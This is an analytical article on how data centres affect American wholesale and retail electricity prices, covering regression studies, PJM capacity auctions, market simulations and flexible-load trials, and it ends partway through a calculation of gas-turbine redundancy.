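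They first studied individual points on California's high-voltage grid. When the lines to a point are full, the grid operator has to use more expensive power plants nearby, and the wholesale price at that point includes a congestion charge. In the year after the first data centre opened at a point, the congestion charge rose by $2.30/MWh more than at similar points without data centres. Across all openings, including later ones at the same point, the average increase was $1.45/MWh. Utilities usually spread such costs over their whole territory, so households near the data centre would hardly notice the increase.

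Ryu and Hiatt then studied 55 larger price zones in PJM, Texas and two other markets in the middle of the country. Wholesale prices in a zone rose by $3.44/MWh in the year after a data centre opened. The increase came from the cost of generating electricity, and congestion had no significant effect.

This second result is harder to interpret. In PJM, as in California, the energy part of the wholesale price is the same across the whole market at any moment, so if a new data centre raises it in one PJM zone, it rises in the others too. The estimate must therefore depend on comparisons between different markets or different times, where it is harder to rule out the effects of weather, plant closures and other changes.

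The analysis of household prices used data on individual utilities from 2015 to 2025. A doubling of data-centre capacity in a utility's territory was associated with a 0.62% increase in household prices, or less than $1 a month for a typical household. The increase was mainly at customer-owned co-operatives and municipal utilities. NCEA suggests that these utilities have fewer ways to protect themselves against changes in wholesale prices. Investor-owned utilities, which serve 68% of customers, showed no significant effect.

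The study presents the household result as a correlation. Fast-growing areas may attract data centres and also need expensive new grid equipment for other reasons, so the true effect could be smaller.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Places compared | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser and colleagues | 48 states, 2019–2024 | Average retail price | 0.6 cents/kWh lower for 10% more demand |
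| Watten and colleagues | 48 states, 2015–2024 | Household price | 0.4% lower for 10% more data-centre capacity |
| Georgia Tech (Yue and Zeng) | Counties before and after a first data centre | Retail price | Small average rise in a subset of counties |
| Alvarez and colleagues | Counties, 1995–2020 | Average retail price | Higher, but no effect within states |
| NCEA (Ryu and Hiatt) | Grid points in California, 2020–2025 | Congestion charge | $2.30/MWh higher after the first data centre |
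| NCEA (Ryu and Hiatt) | 55 price zones, 2020–2025 | Wholesale price | $3.44/MWh higher after an opening |
| NCEA (Ryu and Hiatt) | Utilities, 2015–2025 | Household price | 0.62% higher for a doubling of capacity |

Some of these results are compatible. New demand can raise the wholesale price while the retail price stays the same or falls, because it spreads the grid's fixed costs over more sales. A Dallas Fed simulation, *Processing Power*, also puts the wholesale increase from existing data centres at only 3–5% on average.

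Results also depend on how long the electricity system has had to adjust. Ryu and Hiatt measured wholesale prices in the year after a data centre opened, when there had been little time to build new plants or lines. A ten-year study includes the effects of some of that construction, which can raise or lower prices.

The two estimates for household prices conflict, with one showing a small increase and the other a small decrease, even though both cover roughly the same decade and measure the response to data-centre capacity. The main differences are that Ryu and Hiatt compared utilities while Watten and colleagues compared states, and that only Watten and colleagues used an instrumental variable.

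Neither estimate suggests that data centres were a major cause of higher household bills up to 2024. US data-centre capacity grew about 3.5-fold between 2019 and 2024, or a little under two doublings. By Ryu and Hiatt's estimate, that would have raised household prices by about 1%. Household prices rose by 33% between 2019 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation, according to Berkeley Lab figures reported by the trade publication Utility Dive.

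All of these studies compare places with one another, so they can't detect an effect that is the same everywhere. If data centres made gas or transformers more expensive across the country, prices would rise in states with and without data centres, and the comparisons would not reveal the increase.

### The lack of comparable evidence from Europe

The studies in the table all use American data. The IEA's chart includes Ireland and the Netherlands, but a single point for each country can't separate the effect of data centres from that of the 2022 gas crisis.

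Data centres use about a fifth of Ireland's electricity, but their effect on prices there is hard to study. The whole island has one wholesale market, so researchers can't compare wholesale prices in Dublin, where most of the data centres are, with prices elsewhere in the country. They would have to compare Ireland with other countries, which differ in their taxes, subsidies and dependence on gas. American results are a poor substitute, because fuel, network charges and taxes make up different shares of electricity bills in Europe.

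### Why results up to 2024 may not hold

In a brief accompanying the EPRI study, Watten and colleagues warn that the findings come from a period of fairly modest construction and may not apply to very large AI data centres. Developers added about 2 GW of capacity a year on average between 2015 and 2024. In the IEA's Base Case, the United States adds 48 GW between 2025 and 2030, or almost 10 GW a year.

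Whether prices fall depends on the cost of serving the new demand. In one example, Watten and colleagues use a wholesale price of 4 cents/kWh and add less than 4 cents for new gas plants, even after a 60% increase in construction costs. The total of under 8 cents is well below an average retail price of 12 cents. However, the wholesale and retail prices come from 2014 to 2016, and the example excludes the cost of new lines and substations. Data centres may also pay less than the average price, as large customers usually do. Other customers could then lose money even if serving a data centre costs less than 12 cents.

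The authors expect new supply to become more expensive because of shortages of gas turbines and transformers, tariffs on solar panels, and delays to federal approvals for wind and solar projects. They also warn that prices could rise if utilities build for data centres that never open or use less electricity than planned.

They left the effect on gas prices out of their estimate because they expected it to be small. They calculated that power plants serving data centres used about 2% of the gas consumed in the United States in 2024. Exports linked American gas prices to the world market, and the extra demand was tiny compared with that market. They add in a footnote that this changed in 2026. After the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, American export terminals reached full capacity, so they could no longer send more gas abroad when prices there rose. Extra demand from American power plants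 may now have a larger effect on domestic gas prices.

Because network charges change slowly, some of the spending on data centres up to 2024 will also appear only in later bills.

*Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026) extends Berkeley Lab's data to 2025. Utility Dive reports that the average US price rose by 2.6% after inflation between 2024 and 2025 and is now 3% higher than in 2019. Almost all of the increase since 2019 came in that one year, just after most of the data in these studies end. The timing alone doesn't show that data centres caused the increase, since natural gas also became more expensive in 2025. But Wiser and colleagues noted that higher capacity prices in the mid-Atlantic region were starting to raise retail prices that year.

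## Capacity auctions, forward prices and market simulations

Higher capacity prices took effect on 1 June 2025 in PJM, the grid and market operator for much of the eastern United States. Studies of retail prices up to 2024 therefore do not reflect them. Auctions, forward prices and simulations provide more recent evidence, some of it about the next few years.

### How PJM sets its capacity price

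PJM's capacity market works in delivery years that run from June to May. In July 2026 PJM held the auction for 2028/29, which PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) describes in detail. In simplified form, it had six steps:

1. PJM forecast the highest demand on its grid that year, about 166 GW.
2. It added a reserve margin of 20%, enough to limit expected shortages to one day in ten years. That came to about 199 GW of power plants.
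3. It converted this figure to accredited capacity, which counts a plant only for the output that PJM can rely on when a shortage is most likely. Plants count for about 78% of their maximum output on average, so the requirement was 156 GW.
4. It used a demand curve, which gives the price PJM will pay for each quantity of capacity. The price is higher when supply falls short of the requirement.
5. Plant owners offered capacity, and so did companies that pay customers to use less electricity when the grid is under stress. PJM accepted the cheapest offers first, until supply met the demand curve or the price reached the cap.
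6. Electricity suppliers will pay for the capacity according to their customers' share of peak load.

A higher load forecast raises the capacity requirement, so PJM has to accept more expensive offers or pay a higher price on its demand curve. Sellers can't add much capacity in time, because the auction took place only about 23 months before the delivery year and most power plants take longer to build. Owners of plants that have been running for decades also receive the higher price. PJM bought 138 GW in the auction, so each extra dollar per megawatt per day costs buyers about $50 million a year.

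If a utility tells PJM to expect 1 GW of new data centres, this might raise the capacity price by, for example, $20 per megawatt per day. At $325 per megawatt per day, 1 GW of capacity costs about $120 million a year, but the price increase costs all buyers together another $1 billion a year. They start paying at the beginning of the delivery year, even if the data centres are still under construction.

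The forecast may well be too high, since developers often request connections in several places. The IEA notes that PJM's latest forecast of demand in 2026 is lower than the one it made a year earlier, although its long-term forecasts keep rising. PJM plans to resume holding auctions about three years ahead. That would give investors more time to build, but PJM would have to rely on an even less certain forecast.

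### Prices at the cap

| Delivery year | Clearing price per MW per day | PJM's estimate without the cap | Capacity bought × price | Reserve margin (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | – | $2.2 billion | 20.4% (17.7%) |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | – | $14.7 billion | 18.5% (17.8%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% (18.6%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% (20.0%) |
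| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% (20.0%) |

The price rose more than ninefold in a single auction, but from an unusually low level. It averaged about $85 over the seven delivery years up to 2024/25, so the latest price is nearly four times that average.

A household responsible for 2 kW of peak load would pay about $21 a year at the 2024/25 price (0.002 × $28.92 × 365). At the 2028/29 price it would pay about $237, or $18 more a month. Converting to accredited capacity would lower the $237 by about 6%. Without the cap, the household would pay about $405.

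Not every household pays this much. Suppliers with their own plants or long-term contracts don't pay the auction price for that part of their capacity, so customers will pay less than the $16.4 billion (PJM, 2026). Utility Dive reports that wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion in 2025, 54% more than in 2024. Capacity made up only 16% of the total, and energy made up 60%. By these figures, energy costs rose by around $14 billion and capacity costs by around $8 billion. The new capacity price applied for only seven months of 2025, so capacity's share will be larger in 2026.

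The cap began as an agreement between PJM and Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, and at first covered two auctions. PJM had planned a much higher limit of about $550 for 2028/29, but extended the lower cap to two more auctions in co-ordination with the governors of all 13 states in its territory and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity markets. The market monitor estimates that the cap saved buyers $13.1 billion in its first two auctions, according to Utility Dive. PJM's own simulation of the third auction gives a saving of $13.3 billion.

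With the same offers and no cap, PJM would have spent $13.3 billion more in July 2026 but bought only 77 MW more capacity for that year, because it had already accepted almost everything on offer. However, the simulation can't show which plants investors might have built if they had expected higher prices, and PJM warns that a cap can reduce investment.

The last two auctions were the first in which PJM as a whole fell short of its requirement, by 6.5 GW and then by 6.8 GW. PJM says it may still be able to meet demand, but with smaller reserves and more risk. It planned to buy extra supplies through a "backstop" procurement starting on 30 September 2026. *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM delayed the procurement after FERC approved only part of the plan and had concerns about who would pay.

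PJM had scheduled its 2029/30 capacity auction for December 2026. In November, state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone it until data centres were taken out of the forecast. They warned that customers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

### Rerunning the auction without data centres

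Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates how much data centres add to capacity costs by rerunning each auction with their load removed from the forecast and comparing the sellers' revenue with what they actually received. Its estimate for the first three auctions since prices jumped is $23.1 billion. For the fourth, held in July 2026, it is $6.3 billion (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). The total for the four auctions is $29.4 billion, or 46% of the $63.6 billion in capacity charges.

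The monitor concluded in January 2026 that data-centre growth is "the primary reason for recent and expected capacity market conditions" (quoted in Maize, *Ebbs and flows amid the AI deluge*).

The estimates for the four auctions are about $9.3 billion, $7.3 billion, $6.5 billion and $6.3 billion, falling from 63% to 38% of total charges. The cap now hides much of data centres' effect, so the falling share does not mean they are becoming less important. Capacity for 2028/29 would have cost about $10.1 billion without data centres, at a price well below the cap. PJM estimates that it would have cost $29.7 billion with data centres and no cap. The difference is nearly $20 billion, or about two-thirds of the $29.7 billion, much the same share as in 2025/26.

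The estimate covers all data centres, including those that have been on the grid for years, so it is larger than the cost of the AI boom alone. It also includes what data centres themselves pay for capacity, so the cost to everyone else is lower. The American Public Power Association, a trade group for publicly owned utilities, reports the monitor's view that requiring new data centres to bring their own power plants would largely protect other customers from uncertain forecasts, but would not remove the effect of existing data centres.

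A more basic limit is that the effects of different causes don't add up to 100%. For example, a market might have 6 GW of spare capacity before data centres add 5 GW to the demand forecast and owners close 5 GW of old plants. The market would then be 4 GW short, and the price would reach the cap. If only one of these changes had happened, there would still be 1 GW to spare and the price might be low. Someone who reruns the auction without one of the changes will therefore attribute nearly the whole price increase to the one they removed.

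The rerun also keeps the sellers' offers the same. Had prices stayed lower for several years, some owners might have closed their plants, which would have pushed prices back up. The monitor's figures are good evidence that data centres had a large effect on recent auctions, but they are less useful for estimating how the market would have developed over a decade without data centres.

### Slow connections, gas plants and market design

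In its review of electricity rates, the consultancy E3 also tried to explain the jump from $28.92 to $269.92. Beer and colleagues report that load growth, mostly from data centres, caused about half of the increase, and that changes in market design, plant closures and other factors caused the rest. Half of the jump would cost the household in the example about $88 a year.

E3's estimate is closer to the monitor's than it looks. E3 asked what had changed between two auctions, so its estimate excludes data centres that were already in the earlier forecast. The monitor removed those data centres as well as the newer ones, and got 63% for the same auction. Even E3's industry-funded review attributes half of the jump to load growth.

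The IEA names three other causes: long waits for new plants to connect to the grid, lower capacity credits for gas plants, and a new market design. It also reports the market monitor's criticism that PJM introduced the design before testing it fully and that the results depend too much on modelling assumptions.

Changes in capacity credits can raise or lower the supply PJM counts even if no one builds or closes a plant. For 2024/25, companies offered 154 GW of plants and demand reductions, which PJM counted as 149 GW. For 2025/26, they offered 171 GW, including resources from the Dominion zone in Virginia, which had rejoined the auction, but PJM counted this as 136 GW under its new method. The lower count affected the price less than it otherwise would have, because PJM measures its requirement in the same units and lowered that too. In the July 2026 auction, gas plants provided 5.6 GW more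 accredited capacity than in the previous auction, and PJM lists higher credits as a main reason.

In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate that errors in the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work at SemiAnalysis, which sells data on power plants and data centres, and spent six months reconstructing the model. Their estimate can't simply be subtracted from the monitor's $23.1 billion, because the same costs can be attributed to more than one cause, as with data centres and plant closures.

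High prices have so far brought in little new supply. New plants and upgrades to existing ones added only 525 MW in the July 2026 auction, less than a tenth of the shortfall. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report*, which covers the previous auction, blamed a surge in data-centre load and "the realities of global supply chain friction". *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), published by New Jersey's state government, adds that investors are wary because they don't know how much data centres will grow or how PJM will change its rules.

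PJM is therefore partly responsible for the problem investors face. A gas plant might run for decades, but the auction fixes its capacity revenue for one year at a time, and the price cap, the credits and the demand curve have all changed recently. Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy warns of "an intervention doom loop" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*).

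### Flat forward prices in Texas

Texas is also attracting a great many data centres, but electricity prices for future delivery there are fairly flat. The IEA looked at these forward prices for ERCOT's North hub, a pricing area that traders use as a benchmark. From 2027 to the end of 2030, prices for hours of high demand varied a lot between seasons but changed fairly little overall.

Because Texas has no capacity market, its forward prices should reflect the risk of a shortage better than PJM's forward energy prices do. If traders expected data centres to cause frequent shortages in 2029, they would pay more now for electricity delivered that year. In PJM, some of that expectation would appear in the capacity price instead.

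According to the IEA, traders may expect new solar farms, wind farms and batteries to keep up with demand. They may also doubt that developers will build all the proposed data centres, or expect state rules such as Senate Bill 6 to slow connections. The price of natural gas matters too.

The IEA does not treat the flat forward prices as proof that data centres have no effect. If data centres raised the price by $10/MWh and new solar farms lowered it by $10/MWh, the forward price would be flat, but it would have fallen without the data centres. Forward prices are also imperfect forecasts because they include a risk premium, and because so few people trade electricity for delivery four years ahead that a small number of deals can determine the price.

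The IEA's forward prices are from 5 March 2026 and are now nine months old. Forward prices may have changed considerably since March, because the war in the Middle East had disrupted gas markets by the middle of the year. The March prices are evidence that traders did not then expect a lasting price increase in Texas.

### The Dallas Fed simulation

To separate the effect of data centres from everything else, Owen Kay, Robert Reaser and Reid Taylor built a model of the American electricity supply. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published it in March 2026 as the working paper *Processing Power*. The model covers 3,368 coal, gas and oil units in the 48 contiguous states. For each unit and hour, it calculates

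running cost per MWh = fuel needed per MWh × fuel price + other operating costs + pollution permits

The model divides the country into 22 regions. In each hour, it uses the cheapest available generating units to meet the demand left after wind, solar, nuclear and hydropower. The wholesale price is the running cost of the last unit needed. A second run leaves out the data centres' demand.

The size of the effect depends on how tight supply is. On average, a gas unit costs $47/MWh to run and an oil unit $356. Removing the data centres may lower the price by a dollar or two in an hour when an efficient gas plant is the last one needed, but by hundreds of dollars when they push demand beyond what the available gas plants can supply.

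Nobody outside the companies knows how much power each data centre draws in each hour, so the authors used four scenarios:

- In the high scenario, every data centre runs at full capacity all the time. The authors consider this highly unlikely and use it as an upper bound.
- Two middle scenarios use average utilisation rates from industry data. One spreads the load evenly over the day, and the other concentrates part of it around midday.
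- The low scenario halves the load.

Existing data centres raised wholesale electricity prices by 2–6% on average across the country, depending on the scenario. The Dallas Fed has also given a narrower range of 3–5%. By the third quarter of 2025, the increase was $0.50 to $2/MWh. This would add $5 to $20 to the annual bill of a household that uses 10 MWh a year if the supplier passed it on in full.

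Regional differences are much larger. In the middle scenarios, data centres added about $5/MWh in Virginia and the Carolinas, an increase of more than 10%, and about $4 in the north-west. In Texas they added less than $1, even though only the Virginia region had more data-centre capacity. The authors think this is probably because Texas has built so much new supply. That fits the forward prices, although it concerns the past and forward prices reflect what traders expected.

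Data centres in the model can only use power plants in their own region, but Virginia could import more electricity from its neighbours when prices there are lower. When the model was changed to let electricity flow freely within larger regions, the effect in Virginia and the Carolinas fell substantially, while prices rose in some places that had previously had cheap plants to spare. The model also leaves out the cost of starting up plants and assumes that owners don't try to push prices up. It matches the yearly output of individual units well, with a correlation of 0.86, but their hourly output less well, with a correlation of 0.63.

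More importantly for PJM, the model covers only the cost of running plants, not capacity payments. The Dallas Fed's figures therefore exclude the extra $216 a year that the household in PJM pays for capacity. Still, the simulation suggests that data centres caused only a small part of the 51% rise in PJM's energy costs in 2025.

### What the simulation projects for 2028

For the years up to 2028, the simulations combine official forecasts of electricity demand outside data centres, planned power plants and fuel prices with the data centres that developers have announced. Each result is a comparison with a future without data centres.

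If developers finish every project on time and run it at full capacity, wholesale prices in 2028 are about 50% higher, an increase of more than $40/MWh in some months. In many hours of the simulation, there are not enough power plants to meet demand. Because this scenario assumes that developers do everything they have announced, it is mainly useful for showing what the grid could not handle.

The middle scenarios cut the announced new capacity by 40% and use realistic utilisation rates. Prices are then about 20% higher, and higher still if data centres concentrate their use in peak hours. The low scenario halves the load again, but prices are still nearly $10/MWh higher in some months.

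The study gives no probabilities for the scenarios. It also assumes that higher prices don't lead investors to build more plants than they have already planned. That is reasonable over two years, given how long a grid connection takes, but it would be too pessimistic for the 2030s. The planned plants may also be finished late. If developers build no new wind farms and only a quarter or half of the planned solar capacity, the extra generation costs caused by data centres are much higher in every scenario.

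Where developers build data centres also makes a big difference to electricity prices. If the data centres operating in 2024 and 2025 had been located where running costs were lowest, about 49% of the computing would have been in Texas, compared with the actual 12%, and less than 1% in Virginia and the Carolinas, compared with 39%. This calculation counts only the cost of running power plants, so nobody would build exactly that way, but it shows how much of the price increase comes from putting data centres where electricity is already scarce.

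### Why wholesale prices can rise while retail prices fall

These wholesale increases are consistent with most studies of retail prices, which found small effects in either direction. Energy makes up about half of the US retail price, so a wholesale increase of 2–6% raises the retail price by 1–3%.

Most of the other half of the retail price pays for the grid. If the grid cost the same with or without data centres, and they paid the same network charge per unit as everyone else, their 4.5% share of American electricity use would have lowered that charge by 4.5%, or a little over 2% of the retail price. The total effect on the retail price would then be between a fall of about 1% and a rise of about 1%. An effect that small is hard to find in state averages, and different methods could easily give opposite signs.

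Households fare worse if data centres pay lower network charges or need new lines. They fare better in states where utilities own their power plants, because regulators there base rates on the utility's own costs, which usually rise by less than the market price when demand grows.

Timing also helps to explain the difference. A study whose data end in 2024 might find no effect from data centres in Virginia even if they had already pushed up the capacity price that took effect in June 2025. Retail prices lag wholesale prices because many suppliers buy in advance and regulators have to approve new rates.

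The past balance between the two effects may not last. A 20% rise in wholesale prices by 2028, as in the Dallas Fed's middle scenarios, would add about 10% to retail prices once suppliers passed it on. Data centres would have to use 20% of the country's electricity, without needing any new lines, to offset that increase by sharing the cost of the grid. The IEA's projection for 2030 amounts to roughly 9%, which would offset less than half of it.

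## Cost calculations for steady load, flexible load and onsite gas plants

Because data centres run day and night, they can make good use of power plants and grids. The IEA compares this to an airline that can sell cheaper tickets on a route with reliably plentiful passengers. But data centres tend to reserve more grid capacity than they use.

### Load factor and capacity utilisation

The IEA puts the load factor of data centres, their average load divided by their peak load, at 75–90%. Their capacity utilisation, the average load divided by the capacity installed or reserved, is often much lower. For example, a data centre that reserves 1,000 MW, peaks at 700 MW and averages 560 MW has a load factor of 80% and a capacity utilisation of 56%.

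If grid equipment costs $100,000 a year for each megawatt reserved, a 1,000 MW connection costs $100 million a year, or about $20 for each MWh the data centre uses. If the data centre's load peaks at 700 MW, a 700 MW connection would have been enough and would have cost about $14/MWh. If the utility charges for the highest load it measures, the data centre pays $70 million and other customers cover the remaining $30 million. The unused 300 MW may also keep another project waiting in the connection queue.

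The IEA cites measurements by EPRI, an electricity research institute, which found that hyperscale sites used 75% of their grid-connected capacity on average over a year. Smaller co-location sites, where several companies rent space in one building, used 57%. The IEA's load factors come from different sites, large data centres in the United Kingdom, so the two sets of figures can't be combined to work out how far a typical site's peak demand falls below the grid capacity reserved for it.

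According to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), new sites start much lower than their stated maximum demand and take several years to fill up, and even then their peak demand is usually well below that maximum.

Some utilities seem to plan for much steadier use than this. Energy Central's *Some load forecasts using ‘unrealistically high load factors’* reports that American utilities assume a load factor of 96% for new loads, which the consultancy Grid Strategies considers unrealistic. If a utility plans for 96% but gets 80%, its fixed cost per MWh is 20% higher than planned. Better data are becoming available. *DCFlex Deliverables* describes a library of hourly load shapes that EPRI released in July 2026, based on measurements at several data centres.

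### When a steady load lowers the average cost

Homes have a load factor of only 30–40%, according to *Beyond the Headlines*, a study by the consultancy E3 (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). A utility therefore needs less capacity to supply a given amount of electricity to a data centre than to a single home. The gap is smaller for a whole town because households don't all reach peak demand at the same time.

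A high load factor doesn't show whether a customer adds to the system's peak, as explained in a memo on the website of the developer CloudHQ. A data centre that runs steadily almost always adds to the peak. For example, a system might have an average load of 60 GW and a peak of 100 GW. Adding data centres that average 8.5 GW and peak at 10 GW in the same hour would raise the system's load factor from 60% to 62%, but would also require 10 GW more capacity.

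If each new gigawatt costs as much as an existing one, the cost of capacity per MWh falls by almost 4%. If it costs twice as much, the cost per MWh rises by about 5%. The cost per MWh starts to rise when new capacity costs over 42% more than existing capacity, which is the ratio of the data centres' load factor to the system's (0.85/0.60 = 1.42).

Bertolacini and colleagues calculated costs and revenues for a 100 MW data centre in Virginia, assuming that the grid had no spare capacity. Over the lifetime of the equipment, the data centre would pay about $836 million under the local utility's new tariff for large customers, and serving it would cost $799 million, leaving a surplus of $37 million, or less than 5% of the revenue. The surplus grows to $166 million with cheaper sources of electricity and becomes a loss of $92 million with more expensive ones.

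CloudHQ paid for the study and reviewed it before publication. The study lists the costs of new power plants, transmission lines, and the energy and capacity that the utility buys from PJM. It doesn't include any increase in PJM's capacity price for everyone else, which could easily be larger than the surplus.

### Making room by cutting load in a few hours

A data centre can avoid adding to the peak by drawing less from the grid in the hours of highest demand. In 2025, the IEA estimated that existing electricity systems have room for all the data-centre capacity it expects by 2035 if data centres are flexible in 0.1–1% of the hours in a year (9 to 88 hours).

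Flexible data centres would lose little electricity because demand is close to its peak for only a few hours a year. Suppose a grid can supply 100 GW after setting aside reserves. Before new data centres are added, demand peaks at 98 GW and exceeds 90 GW for only 50 hours a year. The grid has room for 2 GW of data centres that always run at full power, or 10 GW if they cut back during those 50 hours. If other demand averages 94 GW in those hours, the 10 GW of data centres lose 200 GWh a year, or about 0.2% of their electricity.

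However, the cuts may have to be deep. In the worst hour of this example, the data centres would have to cut their demand from 10 GW to 2 GW, or by 80%. If they could cut only 25%, the grid would have room for 2.7 GW of data centres, because three-quarters of that is 2 GW. With a 40% cut, it would have room for 3.3 GW. *Key Questions* gives the number of hours but not the depth of the cuts.

Flexibility also has diminishing returns. In the example, the second 10 GW of data centres would have to cut back whenever demand exceeded 80 GW, which might be several hundred hours a year. The consultancy Evolved Energy Research concludes that flexibility can get projects connected sooner but can't replace new plants and lines in the long run.

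The IEA lists three ways for a data centre to draw less from the grid:

- It can run batteries or generators on the site. This allows the deepest cuts, since the servers can keep running.
- It can use less power for cooling. At an efficient site with a power usage effectiveness of 1.2, everything except the computing equipment uses only 17% of the electricity, so the possible savings are small.
- It can delay computing jobs or move them to another location.

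The third option is the hardest to organise. The operator of a co-location site often doesn't know what its tenants' servers are doing, so it can't tell which jobs could wait. Contracts with customers may also impose strict penalties for interruptions.

The other obstacle is the price of the servers. The IEA expects companies to invest $3.9 trillion in data centres between 2026 and 2030, with 80% going on servers and other things unrelated to energy. If the total investment pays for about 100 GW of new capacity, that 80% comes to $31 billion per gigawatt, or about $6 billion a year for equipment that lasts five years. That is roughly $700 for each MWh the site could use, more than ten times what large industrial customers pay for electricity in the cheapest American states.

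By this rough estimate, pausing a quarter of a 1 GW site for 50 hours a year would waste about $9 million of equipment time. A dependable cut of 250 MW could earn up to $30 million a year at PJM's latest capacity price, so pausing might be profitable if PJM asked for cuts that rarely and customers accepted the delays. But a finished site that waited a year for its grid connection would waste $6 billion of equipment time, which fits the IEA's view that faster connections are a better incentive than payments for demand response.

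### Field trials in Phoenix, London and Virginia

Emerald AI, which makes software for controlling data centres' power use, has tested how far data centres can adjust their computing to the grid's needs. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Phoenix in May 2025 on 256 AI chips in an Oracle data centre. The software could slow the chips down, pause jobs, or give a job fewer chips.

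The researchers sorted the jobs into four tiers. Jobs in the strictest tier had to run at full speed, while those in the other three could slow by up to 10%, 25% or 50% over several hours. On two days, local utilities wanted the cluster to use 25% less power for three hours, with 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp back up. The software managed this both times without slowing any job by more than its tier allowed. It also met its targets in all 33 experiments in the trial.

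The researchers chose the tiers themselves, with advice from industry partners. Paying customers might tolerate less delay than the tiers assume. In one of the test mixes, 14 of the 32 groups of chips ran jobs that had to stay at full speed. If all the groups used the same amount of power, the other 18 would have to cut theirs by 44% to reduce the total by 25%. A data centre that mostly answers users' questions in real time would be able to cut even less.

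*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding trial in London. Over five days, EPRI and the British grid company National Grid sent 22 requests to a 130 kW cluster, some without warning. The software didn't know in advance when jobs would start or finish, but it met every one of the more than 200 power targets in the requests. In one test it cut the cluster's power by about 30% within 40 seconds, and in others it held cuts of 10–40% for two to ten hours. The jobs were training, fine-tuning and batch processing, which are easier to delay than live queries.

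Williams and colleagues also moved work between two 60 kW clusters, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and one in Chicago. When they limited the power of the chips in Ashburn for three hours, about 10% of the requests moved to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW. Users in Ashburn would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for the first word of an answer. Williams and colleagues call this live traffic, but a testing program generated the requests. Both cities are in PJM's territory, so moving work between them can relieve power lines in Virginia but would do little about a shortage of power plants across PJM.

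The trials are good evidence that software can reduce the power use of AI chips quickly and accurately, but weaker evidence about large commercial sites. A 1 GW data centre is almost 8,000 times the size of the London cluster, and it would have to co-ordinate its chips with its cooling and power supply. Emerald AI also employs most of the researchers on both papers. Even a 40% cut is half of what the data centres in the invented example would need in the worst hour, so batteries or generators would have to supply the rest.

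Larger tests are coming. *Powering Data Centers* (Wilson, 2026) lists EPRI's field demonstrations, including a scaled-up trial in Chicago and a site in Manassas, Virginia, that was designed for flexibility and was still under construction in May 2026. *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reported that utilities and data-centre companies were still looking for common operating guidelines in June. In September, Emerald AI, Google and Nvidia launched an alliance to promote flexible data centres (Parker, 2026, *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance to Advance Flexible AI Data Centers*).

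### Lower costs but sometimes higher emissions

*Flexible Data Centers and the Grid* (Knittel, Senga and Wang, 2025) examines how flexible data centres would affect the cost and emissions of the whole electricity system. The final version was published as *Flexible data centers reduce power system costs but can increase emissions* (Senga, Wang and Knittel, 2026). The study uses a model that finds the cheapest combination of power plants to build, close and run in three American regions in 2030. It compares data centres that have a constant load with data centres that can move work by up to 24 hours.

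| Region | Change in total system cost | Change in carbon dioxide emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | −5.3% | −38.5% |
| Mid-Atlantic | −4.6% | +4.2% |
| Western states | −2.8% | −1.8% |

Costs fall in all three regions because the system needs fewer plants that run only at peak times. Emissions depend on which plants supply electricity at other times. In Texas, wind and solar farms provide 54% of the electricity in the model, and flexible data centres make it worthwhile to build more wind farms. In the Mid-Atlantic, less wind and solar power is available, so some data centre work moves to hours when coal plants have spare capacity, and the average utilisation of those plants rises from 50% to 59%.

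When the researchers assumed that wind and solar farms in Texas were 30% more expensive, flexibility raised emissions there too, by up to 5%. With a carbon price of $10 a tonne, flexibility lowered emissions in the Mid-Atlantic by about 4% instead of raising them. Mazumder and Sang (2026), in *System-Level Impacts of Flexible Data Center Load Scheduling*, found that flexibility lowered both costs and emissions. They simulated a fictional grid laid out over Texas, so their finding is consistent with the Texas result in the table.

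The savings are probably close to the most that flexibility could achieve, because the model assumes that moving work costs nothing, a single planner makes all the decisions, and developers can finish every new plant in time. The savings are also much smaller than the cost of serving the data centres, which raises total system costs by up to 30% in Texas.

The paper is also unclear about how much work the data centres would have to move. One passage limits the shiftable load to 20% of demand, but the chart notes refer to the whole data-centre load. If the second reading is right, the figures in the table apply only to data centres that can move all of their work, far more than the field trials achieved.

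### Why 1 GW of load needs up to 1.7 GW of turbines

Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own power plants, and most who do choose gas. Data centres usually aim to have power 99.999% to 99.9999% of the time, which allows about five minutes to half a minute of outages a year. Even the weaker grids in advanced economies fail for only 5 to 10 hours a year, and batteries and backup generators can cover that. A single gas turbine is available only 85–95% of the time because of breakdowns and maintenance. The IEA calculates that a 1 GW data centre therefore needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines, or more.

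Suppose each turbine produces 100 MW, is available 95% of the time, and fails independently of the others. If the site has *n* turbines, the probability that exactly *k* of them are out of service is

C(*n*, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* turbines out of *n*. With 14 turbines, the site falls short of 1 GW when five or more are out. Adding up the probabilities for five, six and so on gives 0.043%, or about 225 minutes a year.

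| Turbines | Capacity | Time per year with less than 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 GW | about 3,500 hours |
| 12 | 1.2 GW | about 171 hours |
| 13 | 1.3 GW | about 27 hours |
| 14 | 1.4 GW | about 225 minutes |
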